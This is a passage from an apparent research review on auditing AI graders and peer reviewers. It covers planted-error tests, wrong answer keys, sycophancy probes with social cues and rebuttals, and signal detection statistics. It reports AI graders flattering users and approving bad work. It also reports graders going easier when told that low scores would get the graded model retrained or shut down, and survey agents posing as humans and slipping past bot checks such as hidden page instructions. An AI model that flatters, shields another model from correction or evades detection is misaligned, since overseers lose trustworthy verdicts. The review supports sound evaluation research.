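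Workers who use chatbots to answer surveys are a separate problem. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Guntuku (2026) compared workers' ChatGPT histories with their records on a survey platform. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on a survey at least once, but it had helped with only 1% of 712,930 submissions. The true share could be higher, since the workers chose to donate their histories and may have used other chatbots. Workers were almost always paid for assisted submissions, even when the survey's instructions had banned AI.

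### New checks for machines

Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine AI agents each complete a survey 40 times in early 2026. They had previously given the same survey to 3,242 people. Some of their checks hid instructions on the page where a person would not see them but a program reading the underlying code might. Others recorded whether the respondent pasted text, or used Google's reCAPTCHA service to judge whether the respondent was a bot.

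No single check caught every agent. One of the hidden instructions caught five of the nine agents in every run but never caught the other four. Of those four, two always pasted text and two always failed reCAPTCHA, so combining that instruction with paste detection and reCAPTCHA would have caught all 360 runs. However, this combination is easy to choose after seeing the results, and an agent's owner could instruct it not to paste. More capable models than the ones these agents used were also available by late 2026.

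Rilla and colleagues found that written answers distinguished agents from people better than timing or ratings did. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors of machine-written text did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person. They had more success combining several traces of how respondents behaved. Both findings about written answers can be true, because Rilla and colleagues compared the average agent with the average human, and two groups can differ on average even when individual answers are hard to classify.

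An agent's instructions matter as well as its ability. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports that AI agents often admitted to being AI and refused to take surveys meant for people. Westwood's program, which had instructions to pose as a human, never admitted to being AI when asked directly.

Most of the new checks test whether a respondent is a machine. They would not catch someone a campaign had paid to favour its candidate, and they do not help with an AI grader, which everyone already knows is a machine. To test a grader's honesty, an auditor needs items whose correct verdict differs from the one somebody wants.

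## AI graders given work known to be wrong

AI graders approve a lot of bad work even when nobody pressures them to. Jain and colleagues, mainly from the National University of Singapore, had 14 models check feedback on student programs, and most of the models caught less than a quarter of the invalid feedback. The prompt included a warning that the feedback might be invalid, but it also attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, which may have encouraged deference. About four fifths of the invalid feedback gave the student a wrong suggestion, and the rest referred to code that was not in the program.

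Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. In a batch of 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid, it would catch about 40 invalid pieces and wrongly reject about 150 valid ones.

Graders could have low catch rates simply because they lack skill, since a grader that finds no fault will normally approve the work. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimates how often earlier graders marked an answer correct when they failed to apply the marking criteria properly. The estimate was 69% for GPT-4 and 99% for Llama 2 70B, but only 19% for JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained for grading, so graders that misapply the criteria are not always lenient.

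### Letting graders vote

Jain and colleagues tried combining the 14 graders' verdicts. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most of the graders missed most of it. A "minority veto", which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 mark it invalid, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

Voting helps most when graders make different mistakes, but these graders often made the same ones. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback. If each had caught just 15% of the invalid feedback, independently of the others, only about 10% would have got past all 14.

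The veto did much better at the researchers' main task, which was to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. A developer could use this figure to decide whether to switch models. The worst estimate from a single grader was wrong by 17.6 percentage points. The worst from a majority vote was wrong by 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired badly formatted verdicts, and the worst from the veto by 2.8. (They used human labels to choose the threshold of four, so an auditor without any could not be sure of doing as well.)

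But much of the veto's accuracy comes from errors that cancel out. In the batch of 1,000, it would pass about 52 of the 75 invalid pieces of feedback and reject about 42 of the 925 valid ones, approving about 935 in total. That is close to the correct 925, so the developer would get a good estimate of how many pieces are valid, but students would still receive more than two thirds of the invalid ones.

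The researchers also used human labels to estimate each grader's error rates and corrected the totals accordingly. With labels for five models' feedback, their estimate for a sixth was off by at most 1.2 points on average. Like the previous remedy, this correction does not show which pieces of feedback are bad.

### Three ways to make a known-bad item

The easiest way to make a known-bad item is to damage good work. The auditor knows what is wrong with it, can choose how serious the fault is, and can use the undamaged original as a known-good item. But the damage may be too obvious. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested models on errors planted in psychology papers. The first set of errors was so basic that the models quickly found them. Litvak then made harder ones, partly by deleting important information.

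The damage to a planted item can also be too mild or hard to classify. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes graders that overlook bad reasoning when the final answer is right. One of its examples is an argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. An auditor who plants an item like this must first decide whether a true conclusion with a bad argument deserves rejection, and must state that decision in the grader's instructions.

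A grader's catch rate also depends on which model damages the answers. In *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), two models damaged answers to school mathematics problems using the same list of edits. The grader, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, caught 67.6% of the damage by Kimi K3 but only 48.6% of the damage by Qwen 3.8 Max.

Auditors can instead collect real failures and have experts confirm them, which is more realistic but takes a lot of expert time. Jain and colleagues' experts spent 200 hours labelling and found 330 invalid pieces of feedback, or about one every 36 minutes. The collection will also leave out any failures the experts missed, which may be the hardest for a grader to catch.

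Developers often use automatic tests to confirm that a computer program fails, but these tests can be wrong. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) warns that tests can reject working programs and that reference solutions can contain errors. Tests can also pass bad programs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that AI agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct repair. SWE-bench Verified is a popular set of programming problems whose tests people had checked by hand.

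The third method is to submit empty responses, as Zhu and colleagues did with τ-bench, a test of whether AI agents can handle customers' requests. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the requests were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should recognise this and refuse. τ-bench counted the empty agent as successful on these tasks even though it had not looked up any rules or told the customer anything.

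An automatic check made this mistake, but an AI grader could make it too if its instructions mentioned only the final state of the booking. A do-nothing submission is also not always clearly bad, because doing nothing is sometimes partly right. The auditor has to decide for each task whether an agent that leaves the booking alone must also explain why.

An empty answer is also about the easiest bad item to catch, so a grader that rejects it may still pass a wrong answer that looks plausible. Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it. Jain and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which leading models could wrongly approve nearly empty answers, such as a symbol or the words "Thought process:", more than 80% of the time.

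### When graders overrule the answer key

An answer key should make grading much easier, because the grader only has to compare two answers instead of solving the problem. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders actually use the key. They gave 13 models deliberately wrong keys and asked them to mark answers against those keys. For example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or with someone who had never played football.

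For each question, the graders saw one answer that matched the key and one that did not. These are the results for science questions when the researchers replaced the correct answer with a random one of the same type:

| Grader | Accuracy with the original key | Accuracy with the wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
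| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A grader that ignored the wrong key and relied on its own knowledge would misjudge both answers and score 0%, while one that rejected both would score 50%. Accuracy fell most on answers that matched the wrong key, so the graders near 50% were probably rejecting almost everything. Not all graders therefore tend to approve bad work, and a grader that is lenient on one task may be too strict on another.

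A grader's accuracy hardly fell when the wrong key matched its own mistaken belief, so an inability to compare two answers does not explain the result. Step-by-step reasoning, examples and more detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Larger models were not consistently better, although GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen were much better than GPT-4o.

Overruling the key is sometimes sensible. A human marker would suspect a misprint in a key that named a non-footballer as a great goalkeeper. Plausible wrong keys did less harm, with GPT-4o scoring 77.1% on the science questions. But after someone breaks a record, for instance, a grader may reject the correct new answer because it learned the old one in training. If the grader's output doesn't show that it overruled the key, the auditor will not know whether the grader or the key needs correcting.

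### Tools for auditing graders

Several tools published in 2026 automate these tests. They make some edits that should change a grader's verdict and others that should not, because a grader that reacts to every edit is no more useful than one that reacts to none.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the research organisation RAND. The tool rewrites an answer so that it clearly deserves the opposite verdict, then checks whether the grader's verdict changes. It also paraphrases answers, makes them longer or shorter, adds blank lines and spaces, and submits identical copies. For AI agents, it edits the record of the agent's actions so that the agent appears to break the rules.

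In a trial with 16 of these edited records, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. A gap of three records is too small to rank the graders. People had to correct 14 of the 16 records before the trial, mainly because the editing model's safety restrictions interfered, which is a problem for anyone who wants an AI system to produce examples of harmful behaviour.

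Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disrupt AI grading more than changes in wording. Their results for student essays are weak evidence for this, because the graders often gave unexpected scores even when the essays were unchanged. The tool measures how often a grader gives the expected score, which was only 37.5% of the time for identical copies of the essays and 35% to 52.5% for copies with a changed layout. Each test also used ten essays, so small differences mean little.

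*EvalSense* (2026) compares evaluation methods. In one test, a model rewrote notes by rephrasing them without changing the meaning, making minor changes to the content, or changing the meaning significantly. A good method should penalise the last version most and the first hardly at all. Methods that used language models generally did better than older statistical measures of similarity between texts.

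MAWILE, the tool that Hassell and colleagues built, can edit the question, the answer, and the grader's instructions and marking criteria. It measures how often the verdict changes when the request is repeated unchanged, how often it changes after a harmless edit, and how often it falls after a harmful one. In a demonstration, reordering the marking criteria changed 15.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores by more than a point, compared with 4.0% when the tool repeated the same request. One conversation's score fell from 9.5 out of 10 to 2.0.

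On the mathematics problems, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 96% to 98% of the original answers correctly, but detected only 41% to 68% of the harmful edits. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, graded about 90% of the originals correctly and detected about 10% of the edits. Some misses may be reasonable, because these graders could only pass or fail an answer, and an edit can make an answer worse without making it bad enough to fail. Another model checks each edit before grading, but that model can be wrong.

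MAWILE compares verdicts before and after each edit, so it doesn't need an answer key, which makes it easy to use on new kinds of work. But Hassell and colleagues acknowledge that a grader can pass every test while consistently applying the wrong standard.

### Human reviewers and planted errors

Scientific journals tested human reviewers with planted errors long before AI systems could review papers. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reports mentioned about two weaknesses each on average. According to *The Peer Review Process*, none spotted more than five. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, did not significantly change the number they found.

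In the same year, Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for an emergency medicine journal a made-up drug trial full of deliberate errors. About two thirds did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In a later study, researchers put nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that the reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine, depending on the paper.

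These catch rates, roughly 25% to 33%, may understate what the reviewers could do. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws has good reason to reject the paper and may not list the other seven. An auditor should therefore also record each reviewer's recommendation, because a careful reviewer who rejects the paper can report the same number of errors as a careless one who accepts it.

### AI reviewers and planted errors

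*FLAWS* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which GPT-4 struggled to identify the flaws in 13 papers when asked for a general review but did better when asked to find errors.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured how much the request matters with more recent models. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. The errors ranged from a changed sign in a minor term of an equation to percentages that added up to more than 100. Each altered copy had only four errors at most, and the reviewers also saw a clean copy of each paper. Some reviewers received a one-sentence request for a referee report, and others received 978 lines of instructions on what to check:

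| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, long instructions | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, long instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The version with tools was Claude Code, an agent that could run programs and download other papers. Given the short request on the astrophysics papers, it only read the paper and wrote a report. With the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 programs to check the authors' work, and its catch rate more than doubled. The model and tools were the same, so many of the earlier misses came from not checking. Some may also have come from not knowing what to check, which the long instructions also covered.

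Even with the long instructions, Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper to check whether the citing paper described it correctly. Zubeldia and colleagues' system, Skepthical, has to do this. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, probably because the models' training had covered more of the literature in that field.

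For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to the clean copies were clearly false. This figure counts objections rather than papers, so it is not a false rejection rate. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. AI systems and automatic checks decided which objections were false and which planted errors each review had found. A person checked the decisions about planted errors for only one paper.

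*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Given a single prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 54.3%. OpenAIReview, a system that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions and claims, raised these rates to 71.6% and 68.1%. Another system, which divides a paper among several AI agents, lowered the rate for Grok-4.1-Fast from 31.4% with a single prompt to 12.8%.

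AI reviewers seem to differ more in what they miss than Jain and colleagues' graders did. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, six models together caught 83.3% of the errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71 while all the systems together caught 93. However, the 11 systems in Litvak's main table made 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper. Many were probably duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many were false, so it is unclear how much work an editor would need to do to benefit from the extra catches.

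All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted from one paper the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, readers cannot rule out that the authors left out inconvenient results, and a careful reviewer would ask about this. Tests that only insert mistakes would not reveal this weakness. Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand, so a few of the 100 may not be real errors.

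### Whether newer models do better

Newer models often catch more errors, but not always. In Litvak's study, GPT-5.5 caught 66 or 71 errors, depending on how much it reasoned, while GPT-5.4 caught 60 or 56. But Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, fewer than the 59 that Opus 4.6 caught. The newer Claude model also made fewer comments (227 versus 310), so it may have been more selective rather than less able, but nobody can tell without a count of false objections.

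Jain and colleagues' graders included models as old as GPT-4. The AI reviewers in the 2026 studies caught a much larger share of errors, but they were looking for different errors in a different kind of work, so the difference does not show how much graders have improved. Running newer models on the same student programs would be a better test. None of these studies tested the models stronger than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 that were available by the end of 2026.

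## Telling flattery from incompetence in an AI grader

A low catch rate shows that a grader approves bad work, but not why. To find out whether the grader approves it to please someone, an auditor can show it the same items with and without a social cue. With known-good items as well as known-bad ones, this gives four sets of verdicts. Suppose the auditor plants 400 bad programs and 400 good ones, and the cue is a note from the author saying "I wrote this and I am proud of it":

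| Programs | Rejected without the note | Rejected with the note |
|---|---|---|
| 400 known-bad | 320 (80%) | 272 (68%) |
| 400 known-good | 20 (5%) | 12 (3%) |

The two versions of each program differ only in the note. The auditor submits them in separate conversations so the grader can't compare them.

Only the 320 bad programs that the grader rejected without the note can reveal sycophancy. It passed the other 80 when there was nobody to please, so if it passes them again with the note, it may be unable to find the fault. A test with no neutral version can't make this distinction. In *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2025) had 12 models choose between a principled and a flattering reply to each of 420 prompts. They argue that wrong choices reflect bias rather than gaps in knowledge, but a model might also choose the flattering reply because it is bad at judging arguments.

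The good programs show whether the note made the grader more lenient or confused it. A confused grader might reject fewer bad programs and more good ones, but this grader rejected fewer of both.

### Random changes of verdict

Graders sometimes change their verdicts when given the same request again. One cause is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Small variations in how the servers do the arithmetic probably explain the remaining changes.

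*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four graders ten times each on the same comparisons at temperature 0. On one standard set of prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed up to about 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed, which implies that only about one item in eight was affected. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

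Random changes in a grader's verdicts make it look more sycophantic than it is. With the note, the grader in the example passed 60 of the 320 bad programs it had caught, or 19%. But some of those 320 were probably borderline cases that it happened to reject the first time. Suppose the auditor repeats the neutral version, and the grader now passes 16 of the 320 and rejects 16 that it passed before. Its catch rate is still 80%, but it has reversed 5% of its catches without any flattery. The note therefore explains the loss of about 14% of the catches rather than 19%.

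Repeating an identical request can also make a grader look steadier than it is. *Reliability without Validity* found that Qwen 3 8B, one of its consistent but position-biased graders, changed 37% of its verdicts on difficult comparisons when the two answers swapped places. The figure was about 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the neutral runs should therefore include a note of similar length that gives no hint of the desired verdict, such as "I uploaded this on Tuesday from the office".

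The rest of the prompt should stay the same too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested graders whose instructions included a few sample verdicts. When most of the samples were acceptances, the grader accepted about 27 percentage points more answers on one task and 16 more on another than it did with balanced samples. An auditor who used different samples in the two versions could easily mistake this effect for flattery.

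### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory measures a grader's ability to tell bad work from good separately from its readiness to reject work. The theory models the grader as giving each program a suspicion score and rejecting those above some threshold. Bad programs tend to score higher than good ones, but the two groups' scores overlap.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion of bad programs and that of good ones, in standard deviations. (This is not the medical "sensitivity", which is the catch rate.) The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which for a grader become:

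d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(80%) = 0.84 and z(5%) = −1.64. Without the note, d′ = 0.84 + 1.64, or 2.49 before rounding, and *c* = −½ × (0.84 − 1.64) = 0.40. A higher *c* means that the grader needs more evidence of a fault before it rejects. The table adds a second grader that the note merely confuses:

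| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either grader without the note | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| First grader with the note | 68% | 3% | 2.35 | 0.71 |
| Confused grader with the note | 68% | 9% | 1.81 | 0.44 |

Both graders' catch rates fall by 12 percentage points. The confused grader has become worse at telling bad programs from good, while the first grader tells them apart almost as well as before but approves more readily. If the first grader's d′ had stayed at 2.49 while *c* rose to 0.71, its catch rate would have fallen to about 70%, so the change in criterion explains about ten of the 12 points.

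The 0.14 fall in d′ could easily be chance. With 400 programs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 0.19 if we ignore the pairing, which usually reduces it. The rise in *c* is about three times its standard error.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how accuracy can hide this kind of change. Five AI graders checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, and some recommendations broke one of the customer's requirements. The researchers varied how thoroughly the recommending assistant claimed to have checked its work. With the most detailed claims, the graders still caught almost every error, but false rejections rose from 39% to 60%. Overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which on its own might suggest that the graders had been fooled. However, their d′ rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.68, while *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58.

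Graders of similar accuracy can also have very different criteria. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of model and prompt, all between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. On items the study calls near-agreement, GPT-5.5 never gave the lenient verdict and Gemini 3.7 Flash always did. A longer, more detailed prompt reduced the average rate of lenient verdicts from 81.3% to 52.4%. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that replacing a grader can change the criterion and the ability to discriminate independently of each other, so an auditor should repeat the probe on the same items after every upgrade.

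The formulas assume that suspicion varies equally among good and bad programs. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends a version without this assumption, because with it, a change in threshold alone can appear to change d′. The formulas also fail if a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, since z is then infinite. A common fix is to add half a rejection to the count and one item to the total, so no rejections out of 400 becomes 0.5 out of 401.

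A rise in *c* can also come from laziness, which is a more serious problem. Suppose the note leads the grader to pass 15% of programs without reading them and to judge the rest as before. It will catch 68% of the bad programs and reject 4.25% of the good ones, or 17 out of 400, which is hard to distinguish from the 12 in the example. To separate effort from honesty, the auditor can ask the grader to list any faults before it gives a verdict. If it lists the planted fault and still passes the program, it has found the fault and failed to act on it. In a related check, Chen and colleagues found that 98% of correct rejections named the requirement that the recommendation had broken.

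### Testing the change

Because the grader judges the same programs twice, the auditor should compare each program with its own twin. These are the results for the 400 bad programs:

| | Rejected with the note | Passed with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected without the note | 260 | 60 |
| Passed without the note | 12 | 68 |

McNemar's test uses only the 72 programs whose verdict changed. If the note had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

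(60 − 12)² / (60 + 12) = 32

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 32 less than once in a million. An unpaired test, which treats the 80% and 68% as if they came from different programs, would give only about 15.

The good programs provide weaker evidence. If ten of them changed from rejected to passed and two changed the other way, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. (For small numbers like these, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly than to use the formula.)

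McNemar's test assumes the pairs are independent. If the auditor made all 400 bad programs by altering the same 20 originals, the grader's reaction to one original could affect 20 pairs, and the result would look more certain than it is. The test also can't show which feature of the note changed the verdicts.

### Choosing the cues

Different graders may respond to different cues, so an auditor should try several, one at a time:

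| Cue | Neutral version | Version with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | "Here is a program." | "Here is a program I wrote." |
| Stated opinion | "Please review this." | "I think this is correct. Please review it." |
| Rank | "A colleague sent this." | "The head of engineering sent this." |
| Rebuttal after the verdict | "Please check your verdict." | "I disagree. The program is fine." |
| Consequences of a low mark | "We will record your mark." | "If the mark is low, the author will lose their job." |

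A grader can also be the author of the work it grades. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) had models rate the same piece of code when the user supplied it and when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work.

A cue often repeats the verdict that somebody wants, and the repetition may affect the grader more than the person's preference does. *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy* (andrejfsantos, 2025) tested a small model, Mistral 7B, on multiple-choice science questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 34 percentage points. The post then put the wrong answer into irrelevant sentences, such as one about a shop called "Answer A". This repetition alone lowered accuracy by 12 points, after allowing for the distraction of the extra text. The unfinished sentence "I think the answer is" lowered it by another point, leaving about 22 points that might be sycophancy.

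Hu and Qu's *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) attributes even less to the speaker. They gave six small open models a second chance at questions they had answered correctly. A plain request to double-check made the models abandon 10.3% of their correct answers. Six lines asserting the same wrong answer, with no speaker named, raised this to 66.5%. Compared with that, attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised the figure to 79.4%, while labels such as "Person 1" lowered it to 57.4%.

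The two controls measure different things, because a model could easily take "The answer is B" as the user's opinion, while a shop's name doesn't read as advice. Hu and Qu's 66.5% may therefore include some deference to the user. A good control for a grader would use the word "pass" without recommending it, as in "We file programs that pass in the blue folder".

### Rebuttals

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether models give in more to an argument when it comes as a user's reply. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model. They then asked for a final choice, presenting the conflicting argument either as a follow-up in the conversation or side by side with the original.

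Seven of the eight models adopted the conflicting answer more often when it came as a follow-up than when they saw the two answers side by side. GPT-4.1 abandoned a correct answer 23.5% of the time in the follow-up condition and 13.4% in the side-by-side condition. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 80.3% and 43.4%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, at 26.8% and 35.7%.

A short, confident reply was more persuasive than a full argument. On average, the models adopted the conflicting answer 56.1% of the time after a follow-up with complete reasoning, but 84.5% of the time after a sentence such as "The answer should be C". Kim and Khashabi conclude that this assertiveness makes models give in indiscriminately. Signal detection gives a slightly different picture if switching away from a wrong answer counts as a catch and abandoning a right one as a false alarm:

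| How GPT-4.1 saw the challenge | Switched when wrong | Switched when right | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 39.7% | 13.4% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Full argument as a follow-up | 49.0% | 23.5% | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| "The answer should be C" | 82.1% | 46.6% | 1.00 | −0.42 |

The short reply made GPT-4.1 much readier to switch, but no worse at telling when it should.

The versions differ in more than their social setting. In the follow-up version, the model has already given an answer and reads the challenge last. The full argument also avoided phrases like "I think", so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery. A useful extra control would be a follow-up that presents the same argument from a source with no stake in the verdict.

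*Jagged Judges* compared how several kinds of rebuttal affect graders. When the graders had to choose between two verdicts, a single expression of mild doubt changed 14% of verdicts, a counterargument 19%, a claim of expert authority 22%, and a claim that three independent reviewers disagreed 32%. *Jagged Judges* also shows that a grader's consistency when a question is repeated is a poor guide to its consistency under pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 changed only 2% of its verdicts without pressure, the fewest of any grader, but 44% under sustained pressure.

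Between 56% and 63% of the changes under scripted pressure were away from the correct answer. A grader that was right on 60% of the items and gave in at random would produce about the same figure, so this result doesn't show that graders give in more readily when they are right.

### Bets

*Not Your Typical Sycophant* (Ben Natan and Tsur, 2026) tests models on bets where pleasing the user means ruling against somebody else. The user and a friend bet on a fact, such as which mountain is tallest, and the model must say who wins. Each person is right half the time, and who speaks first also varies. The experiment used 100 questions and repeated each prompt 50 times.

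This design separates favouritism from ordinary error, because an impartial model should make as many mistakes in favour of the friend as in favour of the user. Averaging over the order of the two claims gives these results:

| Model | User wrong, but the model said the user won | User right, but the model said the friend won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 18.2% | 6.0% |
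| Mistral Large | 6.0% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.4% | 17.2% |

A test that only counted agreement with mistaken users would put GPT-4o's sycophancy at 21%, although most of that is probably error unrelated to the user. It would also give Claude the best score and would not detect Claude's bias against the user.

The order of the claims also mattered. When the user was wrong, Gemini sided with the user 12.5% of the time if the user's claim came first and 23.9% if it came last. In a control with two friends and no stake for the user, Gemini and Mistral also favoured whoever spoke second.

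Ben Natan and Tsur suggest that Claude and Mistral overcompensate when flattery would harm a third party. Their evidence is that the bias against the user disappeared when there was no bet and the user simply asked "Am I right?" or "Is my friend right?". But that change also removed the competing claim, so it doesn't isolate the effect of harming the friend. In their significance tests, they also count 50 repeats of one prompt at temperature 0 as 50 independent observations. The real sample is closer to 100 questions, so the smaller differences are less certain than they appear.

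### Consequences for the model being graded

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open models grade 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, with and without a notice about what their verdicts would do to the model under review. The notice had three versions: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

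In the headline result, DeepSeek-R1-32B flagged 33.1% of subtly harmful responses as unsafe without the notice about release and 23.3% with it. Some results look very much like the change of criterion in the worked example. With the retraining notice, the share of responses to one set of prompts that Qwen2.5-72B flagged fell from 38.7% to 32.7% for subtly harmful responses and from 10.0% to 7.3% for safe ones. Its d′ stayed at about 1.0 while *c* rose from 0.78 to 0.95.

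The overall evidence is weaker than Gupta and colleagues suggest. They report that 58 of 72 comparisons on two sets of prompts went in the lenient direction, but they count comparisons with no change as lenient. Their detailed results show that flagging fell in 46 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in ten, so even their way of counting gives 56, not 58. The comparisons also reuse the same responses and baselines, so they are not independent. The researchers applied McNemar's test to the five largest changes, and the largest of many changes will often look significant by chance.

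It is also unclear whether the graders were trying to spare the other model. The notice about release to millions should have made them more cautious, but they were mostly lenient after that notice too. Gupta and colleagues suspect that training has made models avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. Alternatively, any prominent extra paragraph may change the graders' threshold. The neutral version had no paragraph of similar length, so the experiment can't rule this out.

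Reading a grader's reasoning may not be enough to tell whether it is flattering or incompetent. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and a keyword search of 4,560 of these texts found no mention of the consequences. The search could have missed unusual phrasing, but an auditor shouldn't expect a grader's reasoning to reveal that a notice affected the verdict.

### When the cue is evidence

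One objection to the whole method is that a grader may be right to change its verdict. A program that a senior engineer has checked probably is more likely to work. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) therefore treats sycophancy about facts as changing a belief more than the evidence justifies.

How much a cue should change a grader's verdict depends on how often the cue accompanies good and bad work. Suppose a grader thinks there is an 80% chance that a program is faulty, or odds of 4 to 1. Then it learns that a senior engineer approved the program. If senior engineers approve 90% of good programs and 60% of faulty ones, the odds fall to 4 × 60/90, or about 2.7 to 1, and the chance of a fault is still 73%. A grader that now considers the program probably fine has overreacted. If authors are equally likely to express pride in good and bad programs, a proud note should have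 no effect.

The auditor can therefore start with cues that carry no information and faults the grader can confirm for itself. If a program plainly crashes when it runs, the head of engineering's approval should hardly affect the verdict. For cues that carry information, the auditor can tell the grader how reliable the source is and check whether the grader's verdicts change by as much as that reliability warrants.

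*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) did something similar with graders that checked whether documents were up to date. An incomplete record had led them to miss some outdated documents. When the record was presented as less authoritative or came with a warning that it was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of the documents it had made them miss, but their false alarms returned too. This suggests that they had switched from trusting the record to trusting the documents, rather than weighing the two case by case. The test used only 24 pairs, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

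A more accurate verdict doesn't prove that the grader used the cue well. *BASIL* (2025), which compares models' beliefs with those that follow from probability theory, found that when a model updates its beliefs too little, social pressure can push it toward the right belief by accident.

A grader can change its criterion without being at fault. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four graders given a more lenient set of rules changed between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe". They were following instructions, which an organisation can use to set a grader's standard. A grader is at fault if it lowers that standard because a program's author sounds proud of the work.

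### Harshness after a hostile cue

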